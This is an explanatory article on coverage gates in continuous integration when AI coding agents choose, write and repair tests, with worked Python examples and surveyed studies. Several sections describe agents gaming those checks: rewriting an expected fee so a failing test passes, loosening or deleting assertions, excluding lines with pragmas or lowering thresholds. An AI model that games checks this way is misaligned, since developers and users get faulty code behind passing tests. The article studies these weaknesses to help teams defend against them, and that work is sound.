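# Coverage gates when AI agents select, write and repair the tests

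## What a coverage gate measures and where agents can change it

A coverage gate is an automated rule that blocks a proposed change to a program unless the program's tests pass and execute at least a set share of its code. Teams use coverage gates to keep untested code out of their products. Many teams now also use coding agents, which are AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, that repeatedly read a repository (a project's files and their history), edit files and run commands until they judge the task done. Agents choose which tests to run, write new tests to raise the coverage figure and repair tests that fail. An agent that writes a change can therefore also alter the tests that check it.

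### Tests and the route a change takes

A unit test is a short program that runs a small piece of another program, often a single function, and compares the result with the expected one. The comparison is usually an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, such as "the delivery fee for an 80-dollar order equals 0". Developers call a project's tests its test suite and the code that users run production code.

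Many functions depend on something slow or unpredictable, such as a database or a web service. A test can replace that dependency with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. Strictly, a mock is one of several kinds of stand-in, but *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) uses the word for all of them, as many developers do. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a pass carries over to the real system only if the mock behaves like the dependency it replaces.

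Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that others can review before anyone merges it into the main version of the code. Opening a pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program, runs the tests and reports each result as a "status check". The project's administrators can mark some of these checks as required. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a required check must be successful, skipped or neutral before a merge, according to *About protected branches*, so a check that never ran can still satisfy the requirement. By default, administrators can also bypass the rule.

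### Line, branch and diff coverage

A coverage tool records which lines of production code run while the tests run. Blank lines and comments do not count, and a project can exclude further lines. The definition in Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, comes down to this:

*line coverage = countable lines that at least one test executes ÷ all countable lines*

For example, an online shop might have a function that sets its delivery fee. Orders of 50 dollars or more ship free, smaller orders cost 5 dollars to deliver, and order totals are always whole dollars.

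```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

A test that calls this function once, with a total of 80, executes all five lines, so line coverage is 100%. But the `if` line can lead to two places: the line that sets the fee to 0, or straight to the `return`. A total of 80 only ever leads to the line that sets the fee to 0. Branch coverage counts these destinations:

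*branch coverage = branch destinations that the tests reach ÷ all branch destinations*

Branch coverage here is one out of two, or 50%. Coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, can combine line and branch coverage into one number. According to Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement*, every line and every branch destination counts as one opportunity for execution. The single call covers six of the seven opportunities, or 86%. The tool measures branches only if the project turns that option on, so a project with the default settings would see 100%.

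Both figures describe a whole program, and a large program can absorb a good deal of untested code with hardly any movement in the total. Suppose the tests execute 8,000 of a project's 10,000 countable lines and a pull request adds 40 lines that no test runs. Overall coverage slips from 80.0% to 79.7%. Diff coverage looks only at the change:

*diff coverage = added or changed countable lines that the tests execute ÷ all added or changed countable lines*

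For those 40 lines it is 0%. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) calculates coverage from the total executed and missed lines across all the production files in a pull request, so long files count more than short ones. It reports that in 64.8% of 1,664 merged Python pull requests by agents, the project's existing tests executed none of the changed lines. A strict gate on diff coverage would have blocked each of those pull requests until someone wrote a test that ran the new code, and the agent is the obvious candidate to write it.

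### Full coverage without a check

The following test of the delivery function reaches every line and both branch destinations.

```python
def test_delivery_fee():
    delivery_fee(80)
    delivery_fee(20)
```

The test has no assertion, so it fails only if the function crashes. A programmer could change the fee for large orders from 0 to 500 dollars and the test would still pass, with 100% line and branch coverage.

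The test lacks an explicit test oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the observed behaviour is right. Milanese and colleagues count a test as having an explicit oracle if it contains an assertion, a check on how the code used a mock, or a declaration that the code must raise a particular error.

Developers can measure how good a test's oracle is, not just whether it has one, by planting faults in the program. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault, and a test "kills" the mutant by failing on it. Some edits don't change the program's behaviour. If totals are always whole dollars, for example, `total > 49` does the same thing as `total >= 50`. No test could kill that mutant, so the usual formula for the share of mutants killed leaves it out.

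*mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original)*

One mutant of the delivery function raises the ordinary fee from 5 to 6, another raises the fee for large orders from 0 to 1, and a third replaces `>=` with `>`. Assertions about orders of 80 and 20 dollars kill the first two. The third survives because it returns 0 for 80 and 5 for 20, as the original does. Killing it by hand requires finding an input for which the two programs return different fees, and the only one is 50. The original returns 0 because 50 >= 50 is true, while the mutant returns 5 because 50 > 50 is false. The assertion `delivery_fee(50) == 0` therefore passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

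| What the test does | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the function with 80, no assertion | 100% | 50% | 0 of 3 |
| Calls it with 80 and 20, no assertion | 100% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Asserts the fees for 80 and 20 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| Asserts the fees for 80, 20 and 50 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |

A gate on line coverage treats all four tests alike. Adding branch coverage distinguishes only the single call from the others. Low coverage is still informative, because a test cannot detect a fault in code it never runs, but how well high coverage predicts fault detection has to be measured.

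### The rule and its inputs

In its simplest form the gate is this rule:

*accept the change if every test that ran passed, and coverage ≥ threshold*

Products vary the second condition. GitHub (2026) introduced a coverage gate in June that let teams set a minimum coverage percentage, a maximum drop from the main branch, or both. In every version, the outcome depends on which tests run, what those tests contain, which lines count, and what the threshold is.

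The rule covers only tests "that ran", so when an agent selects the tests, a test it leaves out cannot block a change that would have broken it. Leaving tests out tends to lower overall coverage, so a threshold on overall coverage offers some protection. Diff coverage offers less, because a few tests that reach the changed lines can bring it to 100% while the rest of the suite does not run. Agents that write tests add to the set of tests that run, while agents that repair tests can shrink it by deleting a failing test or marking it to be skipped.

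Any agent that writes or repairs tests controls their content. The gate's rule is weakest here because it ignores the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct. If an agent changes an assertion to expect 5 instead of 0, the test still executes the same lines, so coverage stays the same, but a failing test may now pass.

An agent can select, write and repair tests without changing the coverage threshold or the settings that determine which lines count. Whether it can change them depends on where they are stored. Coverage.py's *Configuration reference* recommends keeping the tool's settings file with the source code. That file can hold the minimum percentage, a list of files to omit and patterns for lines to exclude. Coverage.py also accepts exclusions inside the production code, where the comment `# pragma: no cover` on the first line of a function excludes the entire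 function. An agent with permission to edit the repository can change any of these in the same pull request as its other work.

An agent can pass a coverage gate by changing the tests, the set of lines counted or the threshold. Suppose the tests execute 780 of 1,000 countable lines (78%) and the threshold is 80%. The agent could write a test that executes 20 more lines (800 of 1,000, or 80%), exclude 25 lines that no test runs (780 of 975, also 80%), or lower the threshold to 78%. Only the new test could improve fault detection, and only if it has a useful oracle.

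Moving the threshold out of the repository prevents agents from lowering it in a pull request. GitHub does this for its own gate by keeping the threshold on the project's settings pages. The coverage percentage compared with it is easier for agents to change. According to GitHub's *Code coverage on pull requests is now in public preview* (2026), the percentage comes from a report that the project's own CI workflow uploads, and that workflow is normally a file in the repository. Since August, an agent can write the workflow too. GitHub's *Code coverage automatic enablement in Code Quality settings* (2026) announced an option that generates it with AI and opens a pull request for a person to review.

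### How often agents change tests

Hora and Robbes examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025. Of the commits that a coding agent wrote or co-wrote, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the rest. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. In a typical project, 55.0% of the pull requests with agent involvement changed tests, compared with 45.8% of human pull requests of the same size. The gap nearly disappears when they pool the projects (60.1% compared with 59.4%), mainly because agents do more of their work in projects that test less.

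The share of agent pull requests that touch a test file seems to have climbed quickly during 2025. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that it rose from 31% in January to 52% in July. Part of the rise came from a change in which agents were in the data. Devin, the only agent in the January data, stayed at around a third throughout, while the later figures include many pull requests from Codex, whose own rate rose from 31% to 58% in three months.

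For a gate, edits to existing tests matter more than additions, because an existing test may be what is blocking the change. Of the 4,882 agent pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues classified, 1,983 added tests and 1,500 modified existing ones. Milanese and colleagues isolated the most sensitive case, a pull request that changes production code and also modifies an existing test that calls the changed code. In a typical project, this happened in 21.7% of the agent-supported pull requests that changed both production and test code, and in 26.4% of the human ones. Most of these edits may well be legitimate, since a test has to change when the intended behaviour does.

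Agents sometimes rewrite tests' expected results in bulk. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, found that 85% of the test files Codex touched were existing files it modified. Most of those were "golden files", which store a program's expected output, and Codex had regenerated them. Nearly all of the regenerated files came from a single project, so the percentage may not apply to agents in general.

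### Three questions that one percentage cannot settle

Coverage measures only whether the code runs under test. Mutation testing partly measures whether a test would fail if the code were wrong. Checking whether the tests expect the right behaviour requires something outside both the code and the tests, such as a written requirement or a person who knows what the program is for.

The delivery function can charge the wrong fee even when its tests have perfect coverage and mutation scores. Suppose an agent tidying the code replaces `>=` with `>`, so that a customer who spends exactly 50 dollars pays 5 dollars for a delivery the shop had promised for free. The assertion about the 50-dollar order fails, and the agent repairs the test by changing the expected fee from 0 to 5. The suite then passes with 100% line and branch coverage. The mutation score is also perfect, because the repaired test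 kills the mutant that puts `>=` back.

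## How coverage can hold steady while tests detect fewer faults

In the delivery example, the agent kept the assertion and changed the expected fee. It could also have made the failing test pass by making it check less, and the gate would have accepted that too. The gate requires passing tests and sufficient coverage, and neither condition depends on how many faults the tests could detect.

### Why the pressure runs in one direction

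An assertion determines which results a test accepts. `assert fee == 5` accepts only 5, while `assert fee is not None`, a non-null check, accepts any value other than `None`, including 500 and −3. After someone loosens an assertion, the test accepts everything it accepted before and more, so a passing test keeps passing and a failing one may begin to pass. Deleting the assertion is the extreme case, because it no longer rules out any result.

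Tightening an assertion can make a passing test fail, either because the stricter check exposes a fault or because the new expectation is wrong. In both cases the gate blocks the change until somebody does more work. Suppose an agent started from a passing suite, made random edits to the assertions and kept only the edits that left every test passing. It would keep every edit that loosened an assertion and discard some that tightened one. Over many rounds the tests would tend to become looser, even though the agent never aimed for that.

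Removing an assertion usually leaves coverage unchanged, because most assertions run no production code and only compare values the test has already obtained. *Mind the Gap* (Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues, 2023) describes two exceptions. Some assertions call production code themselves, so deleting them can lower coverage. Other tests check that the code raises an error. If an agent removes that check but leaves the call, the uncaught error makes the test fail.

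Deleting a failing assertion can even increase coverage. A failed assertion normally ends a test immediately, so without it the rest of the test runs and may execute lines that weren't covered before.

### Three edits to one test suite

Suppose the online shop also takes discount codes. `QUARTER` takes 25% off and `HALF` takes 50% off, but no discount exceeds 40 dollars. If the shop doesn't recognise a code, the function returns `None` and the website shows an error message.

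```python
def price_to_pay(total, code):
    rates = {"QUARTER": 0.25, "HALF": 0.5}
    if code is None:
        return total
    if code not in rates:
        return None
    discount = total * rates[code]
    if discount > 40:
        discount = 40
    return total - discount
```

The shop has three tests.

```python
def test_no_code():
    price = price_to_pay(80, None)
    assert price == 80

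def test_quarter():
    price = price_to_pay(80, "QUARTER")
    assert price == 60

def test_half():
    price = price_to_pay(200, "HALF")
    assert price == 160
```

Together, the tests run nine of the ten lines. No test uses an unknown code, so `return None` never runs. Line coverage is 90%, above the 80% the gate requires.

The next table shows what each of ten mutants returns for four calls: the three in the tests and one with the unknown code `OLD`. "Crash" means the mutant raises an error.

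| Version | 80, no code | 80, `QUARTER` | 200, `HALF` | 80, `OLD` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 160 | `None` |
| 1. `is None` becomes `is not None` | `None` | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| 2. `return total` becomes `return 0` | 0 | 60 | 160 | `None` |
| 3. `not in` becomes `in` | 80 | `None` | `None` | crash |
| 4. `return None` becomes `return total` | 80 | 60 | 160 | 80 |
| 5. `total * rates[code]` becomes `total + rates[code]` | 80 | 40 | 160 | `None` |
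| 6. `> 40` becomes `< 40` | 80 | 40 | 100 | `None` |
| 7. `discount = 40` becomes `discount = 41` | 80 | 60 | 159 | `None` |
| 8. `discount = 40` becomes `discount = None` | 80 | 60 | crash | `None` |
| 9. `total - discount` becomes `total + discount` | 80 | 100 | 240 | `None` |
| 10. `code not in rates` becomes `False` | 80 | 60 | 160 | crash |

The original tests kill every mutant except 4 and 10, which differ from the original only for an unknown code. Now an agent makes three edits, one after another:

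- In `test_half`, it loosens `assert price == 160` to `assert price is not None`.
- In `test_quarter`, it deletes the assertion and keeps the call.
- It adds a test that calls `price_to_pay(80, "OLD")` and asserts nothing.

All the tests still pass on the original function after each edit.

| Test suite | Line coverage | Mutants killed | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 80% |
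| After loosening `test_half` | 90% | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 70% |
| After also deleting the assertion in `test_quarter` | 90% | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 40% |
| After also adding the test without an assertion | 100% | 1, 2, 3, 8, 10 | 50% |

Loosening `test_half` reduces the number of mutants killed by just one. Mutant 7 survives because it returns 159, which is not `None`, and no other test reaches the line it alters. The loosened test would also accept the wrong prices from mutants 1, 6 and 9, but `test_quarter` still rejects those. Deleting the assertion in `test_quarter` as well lets mutants 5, 6 and 9 survive. Mutant 9 adds the discount instead of subtracting it, so a customer with a 25% discount on an 80-dollar order would pay 100 dollars, and every test would pass.

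The added test has no assertion, but it still catches mutant 10, which skips the check for unknown codes and crashes when it tries to look up `OLD` in the table of rates. Mutant 8 is killed throughout because it also crashes, since Python cannot subtract `None` from a number. But the added test runs `return None` without checking the result, so mutant 4, which charges full price for an unknown code, survives.

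From start to finish, coverage rises from 90% to 100% while the mutation score falls from 80% to 50%. Branch coverage would not have revealed the decline either, because it rises from 83% (five of six destinations) to 100%.

Agents often submit similar edits. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classifies 80.2% of the agents' test-file patches in its data as weak. The weak categories include tests with no assertion and tests with only a non-null check. The classification leaves out crashes, so a "weak" test may still detect some faults.

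### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. He was writing about British monetary policy. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

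This model closely fits a coverage gate. In the model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but cannot observe it, so it permits any state *s* in which a proxy *M* reaches a threshold *c*, written *M(s) ≥ c*. For a coverage gate, the regulator is the team, the goal is fault detection, the proxy is coverage and the threshold is 80%.

**Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. For example, the tests for a module that mostly sets up variables and writes log messages may reach 95% coverage because the code is easy to run from end to end, not because the tests are good. A team that ranks its modules by coverage will overrate this one even if everybody wrote their tests in good faith. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

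An **extremal** effect occurs when a proxy tracks the goal over its usual range, but strong selection pushes it outside that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. A team might notice that modules with 70% coverage have fewer bugs than those with 40%, and conclude that it should require 100%. The remaining lines are often error handlers that are hard to reach, and a test written only to reach them may check very little, even if its author had no bad intent.

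In the **causal** case, someone changes the proxy without changing whatever used to link it to the goal. A careful developer tends to write tests that reach a lot of code and also check the results. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, name developers' wish to write effective tests as one possible common cause of high coverage and high fault detection. If the team then tells a tool to raise coverage, coverage rises, but the new tests may not check the results as carefully. The test for the unknown discount code is a small example. The team can cause this itself, even when the tool follows its instructions and nobody intends to game the metric.

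The **adversarial** variant is the only one that requires a second party with a different goal to act on the proxy. That party need not intend to deceive anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An agent that is rewarded for passing the gate and loosens an assertion to do so fits this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which tested how language models exploit a learned score, argues that its results should show no adversarial effects because its models were too weak to manipulate the score.

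A reviewer who finds `assert price is not None` in a pull request cannot tell from that line whether the agent misunderstood the requirement, took the easiest way to make the test pass or knowingly hid a failure, because all three can produce the same edit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. In testing, the gate's coverage requirement and its requirement that tests pass seem to carry different risks. Pressure to raise coverage can add useless tests, but adding a test cannot reduce the faults that a suite detects, whereas pressure to make tests pass can weaken or remove checks that worked.

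### Coverage as a proxy in human-written tests

The best-known evidence against coverage targets predates coding agents. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling the tests of five large Java programs. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, then used Kendall's tau to compare how the two measures ranked the suites. Tau runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

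Across the five programs, the correlation between statement coverage, a close relative of line coverage, and the share of all mutants killed ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. But larger suites both run more code and kill more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. It fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, still high enough to be useful, for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

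Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured the share of mutants each suite killed, counting only those in code the suite had run. For one program, this share tended to fall as coverage rose (a correlation of −0.35). They concluded that coverage helps to find poorly tested code but is a bad quality target.

Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this kind of experiment, in which Chen and colleagues argue that random suites of a fixed size are unrealistic because developers don't set out to write a set number of tests. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding one fixed weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. In their simulations with 231 real bugs, choosing tests for the coverage they added detected more bugs than choosing the same number at random. Coverage is a better guide than the 2014 result suggests, at least for deciding which human-written test to add next.

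The same simulations also show that coverage can hold steady while fault detection falls. Chen and colleagues started with suites that detected a bug and removed tests that looked redundant by coverage, so the smaller suites had the same coverage as the originals. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect the bug, even though no assertions had been weakened. When the smaller suites had to kill the same mutants instead, most could still detect the bug.

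Jain and colleagues measured the distance between running code and checking it, which they call the oracle gap:

*oracle gap = coverage − mutation score*

In the discount example, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 50. Across 45 Java projects, Jain and colleagues found that coverage and mutation score rose together overall (a correlation of about 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1). But much of that correlation arises because tests cannot kill mutants in code they never run. For only the lines that tests ran, the correlation was 0.15.

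The gap also varied far more among well-covered files. Its standard deviation was about 5 points for files with up to 25% coverage and 29 points for files with at least 75%. This is partly because a file with little coverage has little room for a large gap. Even so, an 80% threshold admits files from the range where coverage predicts the mutation score least accurately.

Jain and colleagues inspected the 26 files that had more than 80% coverage but a mutation score below 20%. At least 12 clearly lacked several assertions, and another 7 lacked one particular kind of assertion. The other 7 were false alarms because the mutants changed things few teams would test, such as log messages.

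Jain and colleagues then removed assertions from the tests of 25 well-tested files. On average the gap widened, as expected. For one file, `ShardingService`, the gap in the code that tests ran was 29 points with all the assertions, 32 with half of them and about 41 with none. The change is moderate partly because they left integration tests and tests for expected errors intact, and these still killed mutants.

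Two commits show how poorly coverage reflects the value of new tests. In the database library lmdbjava, a new test raised a file's coverage from 88.6% to 99.6% but its mutation score only from 41.1% to 47.9%, because the test exercised the case in which nothing goes wrong. In another project, ElasticJob, new tests for failure cases raised the mutation score from 63.9% to 72.2%, while coverage rose only from 97.5% to 97.6%. A coverage gate would have registered almost no improvement from the ElasticJob tests, even though they were more useful.

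### Coverage as a proxy in tests by language models

These results might not carry over to language models, which usually write tests by reading the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, tested this with 11 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 13 settings in all. They used 318 Java methods, each in a faulty and a corrected version, from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in open-source projects.

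Every model wrote one set of tests after reading the corrected method and another after reading the faulty one, which produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one. Zhao and colleagues then correlated coverage with the share of bugs detected.

| Comparison | Tests written from correct code | Tests written from faulty code |
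|---|---|---|
| Between models, one average per setting | 0.62 for statement coverage, 0.86 for branch coverage | Weak |
| All models' suites pooled | 0.37 to 0.48 for both | Weak |
| Between suites by the same model | Mostly below 0.2 | Weak |

"Weak" here means below 0.4. The number of tests mattered little. With ten tests per suite, the correlation between models for branch coverage was still 0.86. Mutation score also reached 0.86 between models, and it too was a weak guide within a single model.

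The bottom row of the table matters most for a coverage gate, because a gate usually checks one pull request after another, often from the same agent. In that setting, coverage was a weak predictor of whether the tests would catch a bug, even when the code was correct. Average branch coverage can still help someone choose between models.

The contrast between correct and faulty code comes from where models get their expected results. A model that reads a correct method can get correct expected results from what the method does. The test's chance of catching a later bug then depends largely on whether it reaches the code where the bug appears, so models that reach more branches tend to catch more bugs. General ability may also contribute, since a stronger model could both reach more code and write better assertions.

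If a method is already wrong, a test that records its current behaviour treats the mistake as correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a Java method that compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even when Java stores the two in different types of object, but the faulty version returned false. The same model generated a test asserting true when given the correct version and a test asserting false when given the faulty one. The second test runs the faulty code and adds to coverage, but it passes, so the bug goes undetected. Running more of a faulty method creates more chances to reach a bug, but also more chances for the model to write assertions that treat the bug as intended behaviour.

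Mutation testing does not solve this problem, because it requires a suite that passes on the current code. Any test that exposed the existing bug would fail, so that test would have to be removed before the measurement began.

The comparison between models uses only 13 data points, and the experiment used one programming language and one style of prompt. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may recognise more of the faults in the code they read.

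Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a similar pattern when models wrote both the code and the tests. In their terms, a test *triggers* a fault if it makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's, and *detects* the fault if it also rejects that output. They assembled suites that matched the highest coverage or mutation score their pool of generated tests could reach. On average, these suites triggered between 32% and 39% of 6,066 faults but detected only about 1% to 2%. For nearly all the faults they triggered, the tests' assertions accepted the wrong output.

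Those detection rates apply to hard cases. Hamidi and colleagues discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs because almost any test would expose them, then kept only the hardest fault for each task. When they hid the code and asked models to derive the expected results from the task description alone, detection improved by around 6.6% on average, but most faults remained undetected.

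## Choosing which tests run and which lines count

Good assertions help only if the test runs, and many large projects cannot practically run every test on every change. *FastCI* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the testing of a framework that ByteDance uses to train language models. The framework's developers submit more than 200 pull requests a week, and a single CI run takes over four hours on average, even with thousands of dedicated GPUs. Coding agents add to the load. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, the company's CI jobs increased 25-fold in six months, and its engineers patched their test selection service three times before they found a lasting solution.

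*Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier study of 13,961 sets of changes, in which only about 8% to 17% of the tests were relevant to a typical change. Skipping the others saves a lot, provided that they can be identified reliably.

### How regression test selection works

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Regression test selection means running only the tests that a change could affect, and it usually goes like this:

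1. Map the change to units of code, such as files or functions.
2. Find the tests that depend on those units, directly or through other code.
3. Run those tests and skip the rest.

Suppose the online shop's `order_total` function adds the results of `price_to_pay` and `delivery_fee`, and has its own test. If a developer edits `delivery_fee`, the selection should include the delivery test and the `order_total` test. It can leave out `test_quarter`, which never runs `delivery_fee`. A tool that selected only tests that call `delivery_fee` by name would miss the `order_total` test.

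A test selection is safe if it includes every test whose result a code change could alter. Running every test is safe but saves nothing, so researchers report both how often a method is safe and how many tests it skips. Some also report recall, the share of affected tests that the method keeps.

### Selecting tests by what they depend on

Static analysis finds dependencies by reading the code without running it. The simplest version works on whole files and selects a test if any file it imports, directly or indirectly, has changed. In Python this skips few tests, because importing one part of a package also runs the start-up files of every package that contains it, and those files import others. In the ten projects that Wang and colleagues studied, the average test file imported 83% of the source files. Their file-level tool was safe for all 500 commits (saved sets of edits) in their data,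 but it skipped only 7.4% of the test files. An existing tool, BabelRTS, ignores many indirect imports. It skipped 28.4% of the test files but was safe for only 76.6% of the commits. For the plotting library matplotlib, it was safe for only 14% of the commits, because it looked for the library's code in the wrong folder.

Tracking functions instead of files is more precise, but it requires knowing which function each call refers to, and Python often determines that only when the program runs. Wang and colleagues' own tool, NameRTS, therefore matches functions by name. If a test uses the name `save`, NameRTS treats every function called `save` as one the test might reach, then does the same with the names used inside those functions. Because this alone would soon select nearly every test, NameRTS also removes the least plausible links, partly by checking what each test executed in earlier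 runs.

NameRTS skipped 69.9% of the test files, while a perfect selection would have skipped 80.7%. It was safe for 498 of the 500 commits. One miss was in the documentation tool Sphinx, because an outside library called a function in the project and NameRTS does not analyse outside libraries. The other was in pylint, a tool that checks Python code. An earlier test had left data in a shared cache, so a later test skipped the function that would have linked it to the change.

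Static selection can therefore be safe if every dependency is visible in the code the tool analyses. The sample of 500 commits favoured static selection, because Wang and colleagues left out commits that changed no Python source code. A new library version or an edited settings file could affect many tests without any change to that code.

The alternative is to record what each test executes and use that record to choose tests for the next run. The monitoring software company Datadog offers a tool that records which files each test runs. It skips a test only if the test passed at an earlier commit where those files were the same as they are now, as were a list of "tracked" files such as build settings. A test that has never passed therefore runs every time.

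Searching all the relevant earlier commits matters for a gate because GitHub allows or blocks a merge based on the latest commit's status. Suppose an agent pushes one commit that breaks `test_quarter` and then another that only edits the website's help page. A tool that examined only the latest edit would not run `test_quarter`, and the pull request would pass. Datadog's rule runs the test again because it has no record of the test passing with the current version of the discount code.

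Selecting tests from records is safe if a test's result depends only on the recorded and tracked files, and if the test gives the same result whenever those files are the same. Datadog's *Test Impact Analysis* lists changes that, by default, can violate the first condition: new library versions, different compiler options, changes in outside services, and edits to data files that tests read. A team can add some of these files to the tracked list or mark a test to always run. Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, violate the second condition. After a flaky test passes once, the tool can skip it until a relevant file changes.

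Datadog also runs the full suite on the main branch by default. This should reveal a wrongly skipped test before the code reaches users, but only after the pull request has passed the gate.

Recording every function call adds a lot of overhead, so FastCI, the test selection system that Qiao and colleagues built for ByteDance, takes samples. Fifty times a second, it records which functions are running, which slows the tests by 4.1%. Sampling can miss a function that runs very briefly. If FastCI has no record of a changed function, it widens the search to functions that call it or, for a method, to the rest of its class. This makes missing a test less likely but still possible.

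Entirely new code causes a different problem. Qiao and colleagues found that some pull requests triggered no tests, usually because they introduced a feature or module that no existing test executed. These pull requests automatically meet the gate's requirement that every test that ran must pass, so only a threshold on diff coverage would stop them.

### Selecting tests by prediction or judgement

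Some tools estimate how likely each test is to fail instead of tracing dependencies. Facebook, now Meta, described an early system like this in 2019, called predictive test selection. Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* that Facebook's model used each test's past results, how often the changed files had been edited and by how many people, and how closely the test and the files were connected in the code.

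Plyusnin and colleagues built a similar system for the Russian company T-Technologies, mainly for slow user-interface tests. It considers which files a commit changed, how often each test failed in recent weeks, and which changed files are nearest to the test in the folder structure. The system runs 15% of the tests and detects over 95% of the failures. The company's previous method, which used coverage records and hand-written rules, typically selected 40% to 50% of the tests on one of its main projects.

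Detecting 95% of failures still misses up to one in 20, with no guarantee about which ones. For this reason, according to Qiao and colleagues, teams commonly use predictions to order the tests. The tests most likely to fail run first, and if they all pass, the rest of the suite still runs. A bad prediction then wastes time but does not weaken the gate. Prediction also requires a long record of past results, and Jungwirth and Nömmer point out that flaky tests corrupt that record. They propose learning from which tests and code developers edit together.

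Many coding agents ask a language model which tests are relevant. Agentless, a system that fixes reported bugs, first records which tests pass, then asks a model which of those relate to the edited code. It rejects any proposed fix that makes one of the selected tests fail. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey of 242 papers, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) call this method "unsound in both directions" because it relies on a model's judgement instead of dependency analysis. A faulty fix can be accepted if the model omits a relevant test, and Agentless may reject a good fix if the model includes an irrelevant test that fails for an unrelated reason. Omission is the worse error for a gate, because a full run would also include the irrelevant test but would never leave out the relevant one.

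*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examines how five agents tried to fix 500 real bugs in Python projects. The benchmark includes regression tests, which check whether a fix has broken anything else. MASAI, which has no separate regression-testing step, ran files containing these tests in 4% of cases, compared with 45% for Agentless. AutoCodeRover reached 100% because it runs the entire suite. The agents used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024, so agents with newer models may choose better. However, the paper attributes the differences to the agents' design, and a stronger model would not by itself add a missing regression-testing step.

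An agent seems to break far fewer tests when it has a map of dependencies. *TDAD* (2026) tested an agent running on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, on 100 tasks. The agent's changes broke 562 previously passing tests without the map, and 155 when the map showed it which tests to check before submitting a change.

### How FastCI kept its coverage while skipping affected tests

Qiao and colleagues compared several test selection methods on the same changes to ByteDance's framework. They first ran the full suite and recorded which lines each test executed. A test counted as affected if it entered a function the pull request had changed. For each method, they could then calculate the share of affected tests it kept and the share of the full suite's line coverage it preserved in the changed functions.

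| Method | Tests run | Affected tests kept | Changed-code coverage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written map from files to tests | 62.6% | 76.1% | 96.0% |
| NameRTS | 77.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.5 agent | 39.4% | 54.6% | 83.1% |
| FastCI without pruning | 35.9% | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| FastCI with pruning | 25.7% | 66.2% | 99.2% |

The GPT-5.5 agent could inspect the repository and was instructed to include a test when in doubt, but it still left out nearly half of the affected tests. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working out from the code everything that a long end-to-end test will execute. The agent's selection still kept 83.1% of the coverage. If the full suite had reached every line of the changed functions, that selection would have passed a gate set at 80%.

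Coverage does not rank the methods in the right order. The hand-written map missed about four times as many affected tests as NameRTS (23.9% compared with 6.0%) but kept slightly more coverage. This can happen because a line still counts as covered if just one of the remaining tests runs it.

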